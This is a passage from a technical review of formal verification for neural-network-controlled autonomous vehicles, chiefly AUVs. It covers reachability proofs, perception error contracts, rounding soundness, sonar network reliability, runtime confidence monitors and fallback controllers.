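The resulting map of possible moves between cells has no time limit. They applied it to the taxiing aircraft with the image-generating network and found a promising region that they could verify, though some of the required checks were hard for current network verifiers. The AUV's networks don't require this treatment because they run once per sonar ping. Its low-level PID controller may run much faster, but the fitted plant model doesn't represent it explicitly.

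### How many starting states do the proofs cover?

Each AUV experiment covers one box that is 0.0002 wide in each of eight variables. Covering a range of only 0.1 in each variable would take 500 boxes per variable, or $500^8$ in total. The table shows how wider boxes would reduce this number.

| Width of each box | Boxes per variable | Boxes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 500 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 0.002 | 50 | 4 × 10¹³ |
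| 0.02 | 5 | 390,625 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 256 |

At a millisecond per proof, the proofs in the first row would take more than 100 billion years, and those in the last row would take a quarter of a second. Even the range of 0.1 is small, since the published starting points of the four experiments differ by almost 0.9 in one variable.

For the AUV, however, the wider boxes would be useless. If the estimate from the published coordinates is right, a box 0.0002 wide extends at least 4.4 metres in each direction along one axis. A box 0.002 wide would extend at least 44 metres in each direction, which is farther than the obstacle was from the vehicle in three of the four experiments.

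A better choice of variables would help more. Safety depends mostly on the obstacle's position relative to the vehicle and on the vehicle's heading and speed. Dividing an area of 50 by 50 metres into 5-metre squares, headings into 5-degree steps and speed into four ranges gives 28,800 sets. Star sets can take this form because their basis vectors can point in any direction in the eight-dimensional state space. The four remaining directions, which include how the vehicle is turning, would still need a range each.

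The computed set is less precise when the starting set is larger, and splitting the starting set restores precision. Everett and colleagues measured this on a system with two state variables. They defined error as the excess area of the computed set, relative to the smallest box around simulated states.

| Method | Whole starting set | Split into 16 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | Error 848, 0.63 s | Error 19.9, 9.9 s |
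| Semidefinite programs (tighter but slower) | Error 206, 20.3 s | Error 19.4, 347 s |

The faster method with splitting was about ten times as accurate as the slower one without it, and took half the time. But the 16 parts came from splitting each of two variables into four. Splitting eight variables the same way would produce 65,536 parts and take about 11 hours at the same speed per part.

Exact methods also need more computation when sets are large. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the description of an exact set grows with the number of ReLUs that can switch, which depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. Approximating these ReLUs with triangles stops the growth but makes the result less precise.

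Adaptive splitting keeps the number of parts down by dividing a set only where the proof fails. If only two of the eight variables needed the finest resolution, $500^2$ or 250,000 boxes would be enough. Clavière and colleagues used a simple version in their work on aircraft encounters, cutting every failed cell into eight. CLIPPER, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, can split the set of states at any step of the run, not only at the start, and can also split a neuron at the point where it switches. It calculates how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate and splits the one with the largest expected improvement. If most of the slack arises at step 7, CLIPPER can split there and leave the starting set whole.

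Verification can be useful without covering every starting state. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) defines a certified region as the set of starting states from which the computed sets stay safe and end inside the goal. An operator would learn much more from a map of this region for the AUV than from four separate points, even if half the map were uncertified.

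### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Rounding creates another gap, because most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. On a computer, the precision of the arithmetic and the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a given machine. Using networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, they showed that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

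Rounding errors usually have a tiny effect on proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a tool that proves that an image classifier's answer stays the same for all images within a given distance. With ordinary single-precision networks, he found false proofs only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched at the distances people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none. He then added very large constants to one layer and cancelled them in the next, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The search now refuted 24 of 9,549 proofs for one network and 7.9% of the proofs for another.

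Murray deals with rounding by separately proving a limit on how far it can move a network's outputs. An analysis of a control loop could widen each network's output set by this limit, as it would by a surrogate's error bound. Murray's theory covers ReLU networks but not those with sigmoid or tanh. The verifier also rounds, so its own calculations need protection against rounding errors.

In the AUV loop, rounding is probably the smallest gap between the proof and the real vehicle. In single precision, positions near 1,900 metres have a rounding error of less than 0.1 millimetres, thousands of times smaller than the plant model's average error. The networks could magnify this error, but only a network with extreme weights would increase it to metres. Loops that choose between discrete commands are more sensitive to rounding. In the ACAS Xu simulations, tiny differences led to different advisories.

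### What a proof about a model is still good for

A proof about an imperfect model can reveal faults in the design. The 12-metre detour in Experiment 4 came from the way the reward was written, and refining the plant model would probably not shorten it to 3 metres. Engineers can correct such a fault before anyone builds a better model. Counterexamples are also useful. When verification finds a collision in the model, engineers can replay it on the detailed simulator to see whether it happens there too.

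Engineers can also use the proof to turn a vague question about realism into specific conditions. Experiment 4 has a margin of 10 metres. Motion between checks takes up at most 0.75 metres of it, and a current of 0.1 metres per second takes up at most 3 metres if the vehicle just drifts. This leaves 6.25 metres for the errors of the plant model and the two surrogates, which is ten times the plant model's average error. The subtraction is only a rough guide because the controller may amplify an error. For an actual proof, engineers would have to add all these errors as sets and run the analysis again. But they can use the rough figures to identify what to measure before a mission and what the vehicle would have to monitor during one. For Experiment 2, they would first need to know how close the computed sets come to the obstacle.

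## What can be proved when the sonar network is too large to analyse?

The sensor network in the 2020 study computes distances from positions, so the proofs never had to deal with a sonar image. A vehicle at sea has only the echoes. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a vehicle that works from them, the pipeline-inspection AUV of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. It has three learned components:

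- An obstacle detector finds obstacles in the images from a forward-looking sonar and computes the distance to the nearest one and its size.
- A pipeline detector works on images from a side-looking sonar and computes the distance to the pipe and the vehicle's heading relative to it.
- A neural network controller turns all these values into commands for the actuators.

With no obstacle ahead, the vehicle should follow the pipe at the constant distance that gives the sharpest sonar image. When it meets an obstacle, it must keep a specified distance from it without losing track of the pipe.

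Ruchkin and colleagues modelled the vehicle and its surroundings as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and analysed it with the reachability tool Verisig. The pipeline detector was too complex to include, so they assumed that its readings of distance and heading are always accurate to within a fixed bound, and made the same assumption about the distance to an obstacle. They write that they verified the mission requirements, but they don't report the starting states, the time span or the running time, so readers can learn more from their account about how to set up such a proof than about how much it covers.

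### An error bound in place of a network

The assumption divides the proof into two parts. The first has to show that the error in the readings never exceeds some bound, and the second that the loop is safe for every error within that bound. For the second part, the tool only has to widen the controller's inputs by the bound, as it would for sensor noise. This involves no sonar images, so the perception network can be of any size.

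Researchers call such a bound a perception contract. In the definition that *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses, slightly adapted, $h(x, w)$ is the reading in state $x$ and surroundings $w$, and the contract $M$ assigns to each state a set $M(x)$ of allowed readings. For a set of states $R$ and a range of surroundings $W$, two conditions must hold:

1. $h(x, w)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every $x$ in $R$ and every $w$ in $W$.
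2. A vehicle that starts in $R$ stays in $R$, whichever allowed readings the controller receives.

A small example shows what the second condition demands. An AUV is $x$ metres to the right of its planned line, and its sonar network reports $x - e$, where the error $e$ can be anything from $-0.5$ to 0.5 metres. At each step the controller moves the vehicle back by a fifth of the reading, so

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.2\,(x(k) - e(k)) = 0.8\,x(k) + 0.2\,e(k).$$

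If the deviation is at most 0.5 metres at one step, it is at most $0.8 \cdot 0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$ metres at the next, so the vehicle stays within 0.5 metres of the line for as long as the error bound holds. A second vehicle has no line to measure from. Its sensor error moves it by the same amount, but nothing corrects the deviation, so $x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.2\,e(k)$. The table gives the largest possible deviation for a vehicle that starts on the line.

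| Steps | With correction (m) | Without correction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 3.0 |

Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to find how accurate the sonar network must be. To stay within 2 metres of the line, the first vehicle can tolerate errors of up to 2 metres, while the second can tolerate only 0.33 metres over 30 steps. The obstacle-avoiding controller of the 2020 study resembles the second vehicle in that it has no fixed course to return to, unlike a controller that follows a pipe.

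An error bound does not cover every kind of mistake. If the obstacle detector misses an obstacle, it gives no distance reading for the bound to apply to. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also assume that the detector never misses an obstacle and never reports one that isn't there. These are strong assumptions about a learned component. A weaker one would allow, for example, up to three misses in a row. At 1.5 metres per second and one ping per second, the vehicle could then travel up to 4.5 metres closer to the obstacle before detecting it, and the proof would have to start from that shorter distance.

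### Proving the loop safe for every allowed error

The second condition of a contract requires a proof that the state never leaves $R$. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split this kind of proof into two parts so that no single tool has to handle both the network and the plant. They look for a statement, the "bridge", that connects the network to the plant. A network verifier shows that the bridge is true for every state in $R$ and the command the network gives there. A general-purpose logic solver then shows that the plant's next state is in $R$ whenever the bridge is true.

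The bridge usually has to relate the command to the state. In the example with correction, suppose $R$ contains all deviations of up to 0.6 metres. The readings range from $-1.1$ to 1.1 metres, so the vehicle moves by up to 0.22 metres either way. A bridge that contains only this range allows the next deviation to reach 0.82 metres, so the proof fails. When a proof fails, Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm splits $R$ and computes a separate range of commands for each piece. If the vehicle is between 0.5 and 0.6 metres to the right, the reading is never negative, so the controller never moves it further right. With pieces 0.1 metres wide, the proof succeeds everywhere.

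Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves through a two-dimensional maze. Their largest controllers had two layers of 1,024 neurons, and every check finished within about five seconds. Giving the whole problem to the logic solver took more than an hour for every network with layers larger than 56 neurons. For one controller, the algorithm showed that the proposed invariant was false. The user has to supply the invariant. The experiments don't include perception, because the controllers receive the exact position. A proof that covers perception would also need a perception contract in front of the controller.

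If no one has an invariant to propose, a tool can compute the safe states directly. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, model the perceived state as the true state plus a bounded error. They choose a function $l$ that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failed ones, such as the distance to an obstacle's edge. For each point on a grid of states, they then compute

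$$V(x) = \min_{e(\cdot)}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T}\ l(x_e(t)),$$

where $x_e(t)$ is the state at time $t$ if the errors follow the pattern $e(\cdot)$. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that the worst pattern of errors can produce, so the vehicle is safe from every state where it is positive. The calculation works backwards from the end of the time span.

One of Lin and colleagues' two cases is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and leaving the 20-metre-wide runway counts as failure. They took the error bounds from the network's errors on test images. With bounds that cover 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for the full 20 seconds. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the original controller fails, but controllers with other settings still pass.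 With one of the unsafe settings, the controller reacts so strongly to the estimated sideways position that a wrong estimate steers the aircraft off the runway.

The bounds cover 99.68% of errors on single images, but a smaller share of whole runs, because each run uses many images. If the aircraft takes one image per second and the errors are independent, about 6% of 20-second runs include at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover that run.

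Lin and colleagues' other case is a rover that drives in the dark. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. They use the safe states to calculate how long the rover can drive before it has to switch on the headlights. An AUV has a similar problem because water blocks GPS signals, so its position estimate drifts until it finds something it can measure its position from. The same calculation could show how long an AUV can safely travel after losing sight of its pipe.

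On a simplified rover with a small ReLU controller, NNV's sets of possibly unsafe states were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about half a minute on a graphics processor. But the grid for the taxiing aircraft's three variables already has about a million points, and a grid with 100 values for each of the eight variables in the 2020 AUV model would have $10^{16}$.

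### A model of the sensor inside the proof

None of this shows that a perception network stays within its error bound. One way to verify the network itself is to combine it with a generator that stands in for the sensor, as in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The generator takes as inputs the state and a few numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything else that affects the image.

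The researchers reduced 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained a large generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's. They then trained a smaller ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the large generator, because verification tools could handle only the smaller network. They proved that the aircraft settles near the centre of the runway within 16 seconds, using two latent variables and dividing the states into 16,384 cells.

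This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out how much that leaves out, the researchers used a verifier to compute the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can make. The check showed that another small generator, which they had trained differently, produced only views from between the painted dashes of the centreline. A proof that used it would not have covered any view with a dash in it. The test does not cover conditions missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

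The largest system of this kind appears to be Cai and colleagues' emergency-braking car, in a version that uses transformer layers, the type used in language models. Together, its generator and controller have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, and its images have 24 times as many values as the runway images. By analysing three control steps at once, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulation showed that 3,517 were unsafe, and the remaining 7.8% were inconclusive. Each of the four latent variables could vary by only 0.01 either way, and Cai and colleagues expect wider ranges to require better tools.

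Following a pipe resembles following a centreline in that the controller mainly needs a distance and a heading. But a side-scan sonar builds its image line by line as the vehicle moves, so the image depends on the vehicle's recent path as well as its present state. A generator of these images would need the path as an input, which would add variables to the proof.

A generator can be wrong about how the world looks. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, replace it with geometry. They divide the scene into objects, each with a formula for how it moves in the image when the state changes. If an arm's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, a tool can bound each pixel of the rotated arm by linear functions of the angle. Where an object covers a share $\alpha$ of a pixel, the pixel's value is

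$$\alpha \cdot (\text{object}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{background}).$$

If a white arm on a black background covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel, the pixel's brightness is between 0.2 and 0.6. Linear bound propagation then carries these bounds through the controller and the plant.

Estornell and colleagues applied the method to three standard simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm. The controllers had six layers and took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps. At the largest size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the two-link arm, and the sets tended to be looser than for smaller images. The method requires a scene that separates into objects with known movements. A simulated pendulum meets this requirement exactly, unlike a sonar image of a pipe on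 a rough seabed, which contains shadows, stray reflections and grainy noise.

### Counting errors instead of bounding them

A contract gives no answer at all when the network breaks it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, make this objection and compute the probability of failure instead. They divide the states into a finite number of classes and collect test images for each. If $C(s, y)$ is the number of images from state $s$ for which the network reports $y$, they take the probability of this report to be

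$$\frac{C(s, y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s, y')}.$$

Together with the controller and the plant, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't matter.

Watson and colleagues build a separate chain for each condition, such as bright or dark light. They summarise a fixed number of steps of each chain with a matrix $A$, which gives the chance of going from each starting state to each final state without failure, and a vector $b$, which gives the chance of failure from each starting state. When one condition follows another, the combined summary is $(A_1A_2,\ b_1 + A_1b_2)$, so they analyse each condition once and can combine the results in any order.

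They applied this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. It estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table shows the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing along it.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
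|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would not have shown that the system works fairly well in good light. For the AUV, clear and silty water could be separate scenarios. If engineers don't know the order of the scenarios in advance, they can look for a condition on the state that holds before and after every scenario, with a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each. The probability of failure in $k$ scenarios is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon$ at 3%, this bound reaches 26% after ten scenarios.

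These probabilities are estimates from a test set, so the result is not a guarantee like the other proofs. The chain also draws each reading independently of the last, although an unusual patch of seabed could cause the same misreading for many pings in a row. Independent and repeated errors can have very different effects, and a worst-case bound covers both. In the loop without correction, 30 errors of 0.5 metres typically move the vehicle about 0.5 metres if their signs are random, but 3 metres if they all have the same sign.

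### How reliable are sonar networks?

There is little evidence on which to base an error bound for sonar. In *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, a survey of the field, Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) found no generally accepted dataset for comparing networks. Sonar images contain noise from the vehicle, marine life and other sonars, as well as echoes that reach the sonar by way of the surface or the seabed. Different makes of sonar also produce different images, so a network that works with one may fail with another. Simulated side-scan images still don't match real ones, so simulators don't solve the shortage of data.

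One of their examples shows how a network can fail outside the laboratory. A vehicle was at the surface in a storm, and its sonar repeatedly came out of the water. This left black lines across the image, and the network failed to detect a wall.

*ROSAR* (2024), also led by Aubard, used this kind of signal loss to make a detector more robust. The researchers wrote safety properties for side-scan images, searched for small changes to an image that made the detector violate them, and retrained it on those altered images. According to the survey, this improved robustness by up to 1.85%. Retraining on one of the other kinds of altered image improved detection but slightly reduced average robustness. Such retraining can make errors rarer, but it doesn't prove a limit on them. The verification tools that could prove one are mostly designed for networks that classify images, and Aubard and colleagues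 consider them poorly suited to networks that locate objects.

Better tools alone could not prove a bound for all sonar images because, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note, there is no established mathematical description of the images a system might encounter. Including every possible array of pixels avoids this problem but makes a useful bound impossible. For example, a sonar might return the same completely black image whether the pipe is 10 or 50 metres away. Any distance the network reports for that image is then wrong by at least 20 metres in one of the two cases, however the network was trained.

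A contract therefore has to exclude some conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds suitable conditions from data and the safety requirement. The researchers applied it to a 6-dimensional model of an aircraft that lands by camera and a 12-dimensional model of a drone that flies through gates. They identified the positions and surroundings in which the system is safe, as well as conditions that might make it unsafe, such as a low sun. A sonar contract might similarly exclude rough water near the surface.

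Within the remaining conditions, tests can support the bound but not prove it. If 10,000 representative images contain no error above the bound, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images exceed it. An eight-hour mission with one ping per second produces 28,800 images, so eight or nine could still exceed the bound. This estimate holds only if the test images resemble those from the mission.

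A fixed bound also has to be wide enough for the worst conditions the contract allows. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a model that gives a separate error bound for each reading, so that the controller can keep a larger distance when the reading is less certain. For instance, if the error is at most 5% of the true distance, a reading of 40 metres means that the pipe is between 38.1 and 42.1 metres away, while a reading of 10 metres leaves a range of about a metre. But the model learns these bounds from data, so they may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions too. Monitoring the assumed bounds during the mission can reveal some of these cases.

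### Has anyone closed the loop with AUV perception?

Recent work on AUV perception does not yet extend to the control loop. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) outlines a doctoral project on neural ODEs, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. One result is a bound on the difference between the outputs of a neural ODE and those of a related ordinary network. A proof about either network can be extended to the other by widening the output sets by this bound. The surrogates in the 2020 study need the same correction.

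The planned underwater application is to distinguish copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, from bubbles in images taken by an AUV. The verifier would check that small changes to an image don't change the network's classification. A mistake would make a plankton count inaccurate but wouldn't cause a collision. Sayed lists verification of the whole loop, with the perception network connected to the vehicle's control policy, as future work.

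No published proof appears to cover an AUV loop that includes a network working on real sonar images. The DARPA vehicle comes closest, since its designers had such a network and analysed the rest of the loop. Their result depends on an error bound they assumed without proof.

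## How can the vehicle tell during a mission whether the proof still applies?

The proof for the DARPA pipeline vehicle depends on conditions that can change during a mission. Particles in the water can make the sonar readings worse than the proof assumes, and a strong current can make the vehicle respond differently to its commands. Ruchkin and colleagues call these conditions assumptions and propose that onboard software continually estimate how likely they are to hold.

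### Six assumptions and when each one matters

The table lists six of the assumptions behind the proof.

| | Assumption | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded | Always |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as its model predicts, within an error bound | Always |
| A3 | The error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded | When the detector reports an obstacle |
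| A4 | The errors in the distance and heading to the pipe are bounded | Always |
| A5 | The detector misses no obstacle | When it reports none |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there | When it reports one |

Requiring all six at every moment would cause needless alarms. For example, if each assumption held with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all six would hold together 74% of the time. The four that matter when the detector reports nothing would hold together 81% of the time. If $O$ means that the detector currently reports an obstacle, the proof applies when

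$$(\neg O \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \ \vee\ (O \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6).$$

Ruchkin and colleagues' printed formula swaps A5 and A6. This contradicts their explanation that A5 is irrelevant once the detector has found an obstacle, and A6 is irrelevant when it has found none. A monitor built from the printed formula would ignore missed obstacles exactly when the detector reports nothing, so the vehicle could approach an undetected obstacle without warning.

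If there are two obstacles, the detector might report the farther one and miss the nearer one. Under the corrected formula, A5 no longer counts in that case, and A3 covers the mistake only if engineers define the true distance as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The vehicle is safe whenever the formula is true, so the probability that the formula is true is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The probability of safety can be higher because the vehicle may stay safe when an assumption is broken, for example if a current pushes it away from an obstacle. The vehicle can only estimate the probability that the formula is true, because A3 and A4 compare its readings with the true distances, which it doesn't know.

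### Combining the monitors into one confidence value

In their work on confidence composition, Ruchkin and colleagues give each assumption its own monitor, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which the monitor outputs 0.8. Raw outputs are often poorly calibrated, so they convert each output $m$ into

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(c \log\frac{m}{1-m} + d\right)}$$

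and choose $c$ and $d$ to fit recorded data. They then combine the outputs $M_1$ and $M_2$ of two monitors into one confidence that both assumptions hold. They compare four main ways of doing this:

- The product, $M_1M_2$, is correct if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are perfectly calibrated.
- The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less.
- Logistic regression computes $1/(1+e^{-w_0-w_1M_1-w_2M_2})$, with weights fitted to data.
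- The Bayesian method starts at 0.5. At every step it multiplies the confidence by a ratio that shows how much more common the current pair of outputs is when both assumptions hold than it is overall.

Separate teams can develop the monitors if their outputs are to be multiplied or averaged, while the other two methods need recordings of both monitors running together. Averaging can mask a failed assumption. If one monitor outputs 1 and the other 0, one assumption has almost certainly failed, and the product is 0, but an equally weighted average is 0.5.

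Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds can give the wrong result when the assumptions are not independent. Suppose each of two assumptions holds 80% of the time, which gives a product of 64%. If they always fail together, both hold 80% of the time, so the product is too low, which errs on the side of caution. If they never fail together, both hold only 60% of the time, so the product is too high. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless violations share a cause, but a shared cause seems harmless for the product. A shared sensor is more worrying because one bad reading can make both monitors wrong at once.

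The central result limits how far, on average, the combined confidence can be from the true probability of safety:

$$\text{average error} \le e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

$e_1$ is an upper bound on the probability that the real vehicle is safe when it behaves in a way the model cannot reproduce. $e_2$ is an upper bound on the probability that the modelled vehicle is safe when an assumption fails. $e_3$ is the combined monitor's average error in predicting whether the assumptions hold. If the three terms were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11, the average error in the confidence would be at most 0.22.

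The first two terms account for needless alarms, which happen when the vehicle is safe although the proof doesn't apply. The corresponding bound on overconfidence omits them because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The monitor can therefore overestimate the chance of safety only by as much as it overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues bounded the combined monitor's error only for two assumptions and left the case of three or more open.

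### How well the monitors predicted danger

The test of this method used a simulated pipeline AUV, which must stay 10 to 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres away, heading towards the pipe at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and must turn sharply left. In 33% of runs, on average, a fin gets stuck and limits the turn. A detailed simulator stands in for the real vehicle, and the proof uses a linear model fitted to that simulator.

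One monitor tracks many possible positions and headings, and outputs the share of them from which the proof succeeded. The other tests whether the last four observations are consistent with the models of the vehicle's motion and sensors. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 194 runs and made one prediction per second for the first 20 seconds of each run, which gave 3,880 predictions.

When an assumption was broken, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were closely linked to safety. The table shows how well each method predicted safety. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, and guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the largest amount by which confidence exceeded the actual share of safe cases in any group of predictions with similar confidence.

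| Source of the confidence | Area under the curve | Average error | Largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian method | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The product ranks cases only slightly better than the state monitor alone, but it is much less overconfident. The Bayesian method ranks them best, perhaps because it accumulates evidence over the whole run. However, all the runs involve the same manoeuvre and kind of fault, so the Bayesian method might do worse on a fault not in its data.

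Engineers can make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily when they fit $c$ and $d$. For the AUV, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its average error from 0.11 to 0.31. In a second test, with a car that has to climb a hill, the same change hardly reduced the overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the confidence as an early warning and not as the final test of whether the system is safe.

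The AUV experiment monitored only two of the six assumptions and involved no obstacles, so it did not test the formula with all six. Combining confidence values this way still seems unusual. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, and usually lack a way to pass their evidence through a structured safety argument.

### Switching to a fallback controller

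A low confidence value is useful only if the vehicle can respond to it. Ruchkin and colleagues left open how it should respond, and noted that the vehicle must also find the cause. A stuck fin and murky water call for different responses, and separate monitors can help tell them apart.

A common response is to switch to a simpler controller. Yang, Zhan and colleagues tried this with a simulated ground robot in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (2024). Every 0.2 seconds, a tool recomputes the robot's reachable set from its current position. If the set touches an obstacle, a hand-written controller steers the robot around the obstacle, and the network takes over again once its own reachable set is clear. This largely replaces A1, because the robot no longer needs to know in advance which starting states are safe. The result still depends on the accuracy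 of the model and the sensors.

Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings, but with 15 steps instead of 10, the computation took 0.26 seconds, longer than the interval between checks. With 30 steps, the fallback was in control for 29 seconds per run instead of 21, partly because looser sets caused it to take over too early. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses a similar look-ahead to check a neural certificate, a learned function meant to prove that a controller is safe. Checking it only for the near future takes less computation than checking it everywhere in advance.

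Yang and colleagues assume that the fallback is safe, but note that it could take the robot into a state from which the network cannot recover. Even a reliable fallback may do something undesirable. In a simulated AUV task in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the fallback reaches the goal by going straight through a contaminated zone. A guarantee of reaching the goal would not prevent this, so engineers have to decide which requirements should still apply in an emergency.

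Many systems rely on a person to respond to a violation. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of 34 practitioners, the most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%). Relying on a person is difficult for an AUV without a cable, because radio hardly travels through water and acoustic links are slow.

### Repairing the controls during the mission

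Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, simulated a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters, that adjusts its controls after a fault. A neural network compares the thruster commands with the measured speeds and identifies which thruster is weak and by how much. The response depends on the fault:

- If a horizontal thruster still delivers 50 to 90% of its thrust, the vehicle reduces the opposite thruster to match.
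- If it delivers less than 50%, the vehicle switches off both, which halves its horizontal thrust.
- If a vertical thruster is weak, the vehicle raises an alarm, and surfaces if the problem persists.

A second learned component decides whether to trust the diagnosis by measuring how unusual the current readings are compared with examples of each fault. Stojcsics and colleagues report that recall rose from 84% to 98% when this component rejected 12.5% of the diagnoses, but the two recall figures appear to measure different things. The published percentages are consistent if 84% is the share of all diagnoses that were correct and 98% is the share of correct diagnoses that the component accepted. In that case, the component rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, and 5.5% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 16% without the check.

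With a damaged thruster, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of 60 missions without the adjustments and 6 with them. (The paper's text attributes the 6 failures to the vehicle without fault detection, but the detailed results show that this is a mistake.) On average, the vehicle adjusted its thrusters 2.4 seconds after the fault. All six failures involved a rear thruster at 41% of its thrust. The network had identified these faults correctly within about two seconds, so better detection would not have prevented the failures.

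However, when the second component rejects a diagnosis, the vehicle carries on as if it were healthy, so it could fail to respond to a fault unlike any in the training data. Treating its condition as unknown would be more accurate.

After a repair, the vehicle moves differently, so a safety proof for the healthy vehicle no longer applies. Proofs could cover the possible repairs in advance. The horizontal thrusters form two pairs, and each pair can be switched off or run at one of four reduced levels. If only one thruster fails, this makes 11 configurations, including the healthy vehicle. Each would need its own plant model and proof, with some allowance for errors in the diagnosis.

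The vehicle also surfaces if the battery is low or a sensor fails, and returns home if it strays too far. If the side-scan images differ too much from the training data, the vehicle first slows down and then stops estimating the pipe's position. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends this kind of graded response in general, starting with tighter limits, then a more conservative policy, and finally human approval.

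### A separate safety layer with written rules

Another AUV, designed for maintenance work, has a safety layer that contains no neural network. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, describe its Last Response Engine, which passes instructions from the operator or navigation system to the autopilot. It has four modes:

| Mode | What the engine does |
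|---|---|
| Operator control | Passes the operator's commands on unchanged |
| Main operation | Advises a speed of 1 metre per second |
| High caution | Reduces the speed to 0.1 metres per second near an obstacle |
| Collision avoidance | Steers away from a possible collision |

To enter main operation from operator control, the vehicle must be moving at less than 0.1 metres per second. It must also be more than 0.3 metres from any fixed obstacle and more than 7.5 metres from any moving one. The engine has to finish each calculation in less than 50 milliseconds.

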